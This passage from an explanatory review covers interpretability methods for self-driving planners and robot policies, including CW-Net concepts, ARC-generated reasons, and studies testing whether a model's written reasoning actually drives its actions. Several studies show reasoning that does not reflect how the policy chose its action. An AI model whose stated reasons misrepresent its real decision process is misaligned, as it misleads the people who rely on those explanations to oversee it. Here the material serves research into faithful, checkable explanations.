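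Their module, CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), sits in the middle of an existing planner. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, it converts the planner's internal activity into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner must then use those concepts to choose the path. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled driving scenes and trained it to reproduce the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that driving performance differed by less than 1%.

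On a real car, CW-Net corrected two reasonable guesses about the car's behavior. In one case, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver thought the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, and CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there.

The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, because of an emergency braking system. The driver had assumed that the planner was avoiding the cyclist, but the concepts showed that it wasn't. The two accounts differ slightly on why. According to MIT News, the model wasn't properly set up to detect the cyclist, whereas Tomov writes that the car detected the cyclist but the planner didn't base its decisions on that.

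Tomov, an engineer at Motional, calls the explanations causally faithful because the final stage acts only on the concepts. This is an advantage over a sentence written afterwards, but a concept's name may not capture everything it responds to. "Approaching stopped vehicle" was active on an empty road, and the display couldn't show which part of the scene had activated it. The guarantee applies to the planner with CW-Net inside it, not to the original planner, for which CW-Net is a close copy with the same limits as any surrogate.

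### Robots that receive a reason before acting

Before each action, some VLAs generate a written chain of thought, such as a description of the scene followed by a plan. In *ARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapted two existing policies, π0.5 and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, to use such text. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy predicts future camera images as well as actions.

The demonstrations came from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings that doesn't include reasons for the robot's actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro described each video and picked out the important moments. For each moment, GPT-5.5 wrote a short paragraph covering the current situation, why it matters, the effect the robot should produce, the next action, what to avoid and whether the task is finished. For a recording of someone putting a marker in a pot, it wrote that the marker was still outside the pot and recommended approaching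 it without tipping it over. This produced reasons for about 1.2 million frames from 75,000 recordings.

These paragraphs are a language model's guesses at why the operator acted. Even if the operator approached slowly because the controls were awkward, the paragraph would still mention tipping.

Training on them nevertheless greatly improved performance. The table gives success rates in per cent on two sets of simulated tasks not used for training.

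| Test | π0.5 | π0.5 with ARC | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy with ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab-120, vague instructions | 15.2 | 45.1 | 20.6 | 44.9 |
| RoboLab-120, default instructions | 28.0 | 45.3 | 36.8 | 48.8 |
| RoboLab-120, specific instructions | 28.1 | 45.0 | 39.7 | 51.2 |
| MolmoSpaces | 17.8 | 45.0 | 39.0 | 57.6 |

On 50 simulated reasoning tasks, such as leaving only edible items on a plate, π0.5 improved by 46.8 percentage points and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy by 50.0. On a real robot, π0.5's success rate rose from 9.5% to 91.7%, according to the *ARC* project page.

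However, when the policies run, a separate vision-language model with 35 billion parameters writes these reasons from the camera images. It keeps supplying new paragraphs, about once a second in one example. Puthumanaillam and colleagues used a separate model because the policies' own language components were better at using reasons than at writing them. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from this larger model working out what to do, which would also explain why vague instructions no longer hurt π0.5.

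A paragraph written by another model works more like a detailed instruction than an account of the policy's own decision. It explains the robot's movement only if the robot follows it.

At first π0.5 mostly didn't. When the researchers gave it conflicting reasons for the same scene, its predicted actions changed little. They then replaced about 5% of the training paragraphs with ones that contradicted the demonstrated action, and added a penalty:

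L = average of max(0, m − d)²

Here *d* is the difference between the policy's action and the demonstrated one, and *m* is the smallest acceptable difference. If *m* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.1, the penalty is 0.04. The penalty is zero when *d* is 0.3 or more.

The penalty teaches π0.5 to depart from the demonstration when the reason contradicts it, but not to follow the altered reason, because any sufficiently different movement would satisfy the penalty. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy already produced different actions for conflicting reasons, and the penalty did not measurably improve it.

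### What happens when researchers change the reasoning

The best way to test a written reason is to change it and keep everything else the same. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Reasoning Helps Action* with two policies that write their own reasoning, the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 and the robot-arm model DeepThinkVLA.

In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 was approaching a junction to turn left. The left-turn arrow was yellow, but the model generated reasoning text about the green light for traffic going straight and in favour of accelerating. When the researchers replaced this with text about the yellow arrow, the planned path changed and the car slowed to a stop. The average distance between the best of six predicted paths and the recorded human path fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m.

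DeepThinkVLA once described a packet of cream cheese as already in its gripper when it wasn't. Correcting the text barely changed the next movements.

To test this on a larger scale, the researchers trained a separate network, TRUST, to predict from half-written reasoning whether the finished text would be correct. When TRUST predicts that the text is likely to be wrong, it makes the policy more likely to produce words that lead to correct text. The policy's weights stay the same, so any change in its driving or grasping comes from the text.

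TRUST raised the share of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning that was correct from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model. It also reduced the collision rate by 30.4% on the 300 hardest of 888 simulated drives, those on which the unsteered policy had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded path. Selecting drives this way can make any alternative look better than it is, because some of them probably went badly by chance. But TRUST also beat a method that generated four pieces of reasoning and used the best one, and that method had the same advantage from the selection.

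DeepThinkVLA's accuracy in describing whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and its accuracy in choosing actions rose from 68.8% to 85.9%, but its success rate on LIBERO-Plus hardly changed. An operator reading the improved text would have had a more accurate description of the scene but little more control over the robot.

The text does matter to DeepThinkVLA, though. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) examines whether this policy's actions depend on the content of its reasoning or whether the reasoning merely restates what the image already determines. As Karnik and colleagues summarise the results, corrupting the names of objects affected the robot's success, but disrupting the order of the steps, the spatial terms or the coherence of the text did not. A reader therefore can't assume that all of the reasoning influences the action, or that none of it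 does, since an object's name may guide the arm while the description of its position has no effect.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. They compared two versions of the Alpamayo driving model on 200 scenes, one trained on annotated demonstrations and one trained further with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The version with further training often predicted the human driver's path more accurately even when its reasoning was no better, or worse.

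Better driving is therefore poor evidence of better reasons. But this comparison doesn't show that the model ignores its reasoning, because the text could still affect its driving even if the improvement came from something else. Karnik and colleagues' substitutions are more direct evidence, and suggest that the text influences a later model from the same family.

Foutter and colleagues also trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check whether the scene, its description, the justification, the decision and the path are consistent with one another. Rewarding a driving model for this consistency made it respond to artificially altered scenes 1.6 times as much as an existing model did. They acknowledge that a policy could pass every check and still compute its action without using the text. *Do What You Say* (2025) addresses a narrower gap, between a robot's written plan and the physical result of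 its movements. Closing that gap makes the plan a better forecast of the result, whether or not the plan caused the movement.

### Summarising hundreds of rollouts

A written reason covers one moment. Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Graphs*, instead summarise what a policy does over a whole set of rollouts. The method has five steps:

1. Record the output of the part of the policy that processes observations, at every moment of every rollout.
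2. Average these lists of numbers over short stretches of time.
3. Sort similar stretches from all the rollouts into a chosen number of groups, called behaviours.
4. Merge neighbouring stretches from the same group, so that each rollout becomes a short sequence such as reach, grasp, lift.
5. Combine the sequences into one graph that runs from a starting point to success or failure.

An arrow from behaviour *u* to behaviour *v* has the weight

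w(u → v) = (times v came next after u) / (times anything came next after u)

A vision-language model writes a caption for each behaviour from sample images. Larger circles mark behaviours that occur in more rollouts, and the colour runs from red to green as the share of successful rollouts rises. Clicking a circle or an arrow plays the matching videos.

The weights are calculated as if what happens next depends only on the current behaviour. Suppose 50 rollouts take a bowl from the top shelf and succeed, 50 take it from the bottom shelf and fail, and all 100 pass through "carry". Half of the rollouts that pass through "carry" succeed, so multiplying the weights along the top-shelf route gives 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, although half of all rollouts took that route and succeeded. The colours would still show which shelf leads to failure, because the top-shelf circle would be green and the bottom-shelf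 circle red. Bauer and colleagues also offer a tree version that keeps such routes separate but can grow much larger.

The choice of grouping method is partly a matter of taste. The researchers compared the behaviours with the moments when the gripper opened or closed. Their preferred method scored 0.160 out of 1, while the same method without one of its steps scored 0.264. They kept the step because it produced the most readable graphs. A more readable graph may therefore divide the task less accurately.

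In the user study, 18 people each analysed three tasks on a real robot arm, with 60 recorded rollouts per task, and chose which demonstrations to collect next. They used the graph for one task, a video browser for another, and whichever of the two they preferred for the third. The researchers had already collected 30 extra demonstrations for every option and retrained the policy on each set, so they knew how much less successful the policy was with a participant's choice than with the best option.

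| Measure | Graph | Videos | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived time pressure, 0–100 | 38.7 | 64.8 | −26.1 (−38.4 to −14.0) |
| Perceived effort, 0–100 | 38.1 | 61.0 | −22.9 (−37.7 to −7.8) |
| Confidence, 0–100 | 61.3 | 58.8 | +2.5 (−9.8 to +15.5) |
| Success given up, percentage points | 7.9 | 7.0 | +0.9 (−6.1 to +8.5) |

The graph lowered participants' ratings of time pressure by 40.3% and of effort by 37.6%, and 16 of the 18 chose it for the third task.

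Bauer and colleagues conclude that the graph loses a negligible amount of information. This is slightly too strong, because the interval allows for choices up to 8.5 points worse. Also, no option made a significant difference in the cooking task, so a poor choice there had little effect. The study is good evidence that graphs make the analysis easier, but weaker evidence that they lead to equally good decisions.

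A graph can show where rollouts fail, but finding the cause takes further work. In the table-setting task, the original demonstrations never had the milk carton in the leftmost position, and only new demonstrations with the carton there improved the policy. A red circle at "reach for carton" would point to the right videos, but the circle would look the same if the policy had been trained on plenty of such demonstrations and had learned a shortcut from them.

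### Prediction, preference and trust

People's opinion of an explanation can be a poor guide to whether it helps them. Zhang and colleagues had 29 participants watch a search-and-rescue agent, predict its next move, read an explanation and predict again. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with an explanation based on the decision path as with none, an increase that would turn a 50% chance into 80%. The odds with the path-based explanation were also 14 times as high as with one based on recorded states and actions. Participants did about as well with the path-based explanations as with ones that a human expert wrote.

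Together, these ratios suggest that the explanations based on recorded states left people worse off than no explanation. Puri and colleagues' chess players also did worse with an unsuitable heatmap than with no heatmap.

Yet Zhang and colleagues' participants didn't significantly prefer the path-based explanations to those based on recorded states. Some recognised that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it anyway, because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants also preferred the expert's explanations to the path-based ones, although both helped them equally, and they couldn't reliably spot invented facts. Preference is therefore weak evidence that an explanation works, including for the 16 people who chose the behaviour graph and the nine clinicians who liked Hüyük and colleagues' model.

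Prediction is a better measure, but accurate predictions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. A false explanation, like a high-fidelity surrogate, can predict nearly every ordinary action, so a useful study has to include unusual situations.

The tests of CW-Net did include surprising situations. MIT News reports that the explanations helped the safety driver predict the car's behaviour on a private track, and significantly improved predictions in online studies that used real driving situations from Las Vegas. An explanation also showed the safety driver that the planner wasn't responding to a cyclist, a fault that wasn't apparent from the car's behaviour. The driver then trusted the car less and became more careful around cyclists, and later analysis showed that this caution was justified.

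However, the road evidence consists of a few incidents. The researchers also used an earlier experimental planner with known gaps, so the incidents don't show how often CW-Net would expose faults in a more reliable planner.

The behaviour-graph study comes closest to measuring whether explanations lead to better demonstrations, but its participants chose from a fixed list rather than recording their own. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues instead let demonstrators explain themselves to the robot. For example, a person teaching a robot to make coffee attaches markers to the cup and the machine and describes what they are doing, such as "pick up the cup". The robot uses the markers and descriptions to filter its camera images during training and needs neither afterwards.

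The method targets a common problem in which policies learn to rely on objects that only happen to be near the target. When a bowl always stood beside the cup, policies trained by other methods could learn to go beside the bowl, and failed when the bowl was gone. In the user study, people found the markers and speech easy to use, and their robots performed better than robots trained on demonstrations alone with the same amount of teaching time.

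This gives the robot information about the demonstrator's reasons that ordinary recordings lack, but only those the demonstrator can identify. Dai and colleagues note that people find some things hard to put into words, such as visual cues they respond to without noticing. Markers can help with objects and positions, but a person is unlikely to mark a cue they don't know they are using.
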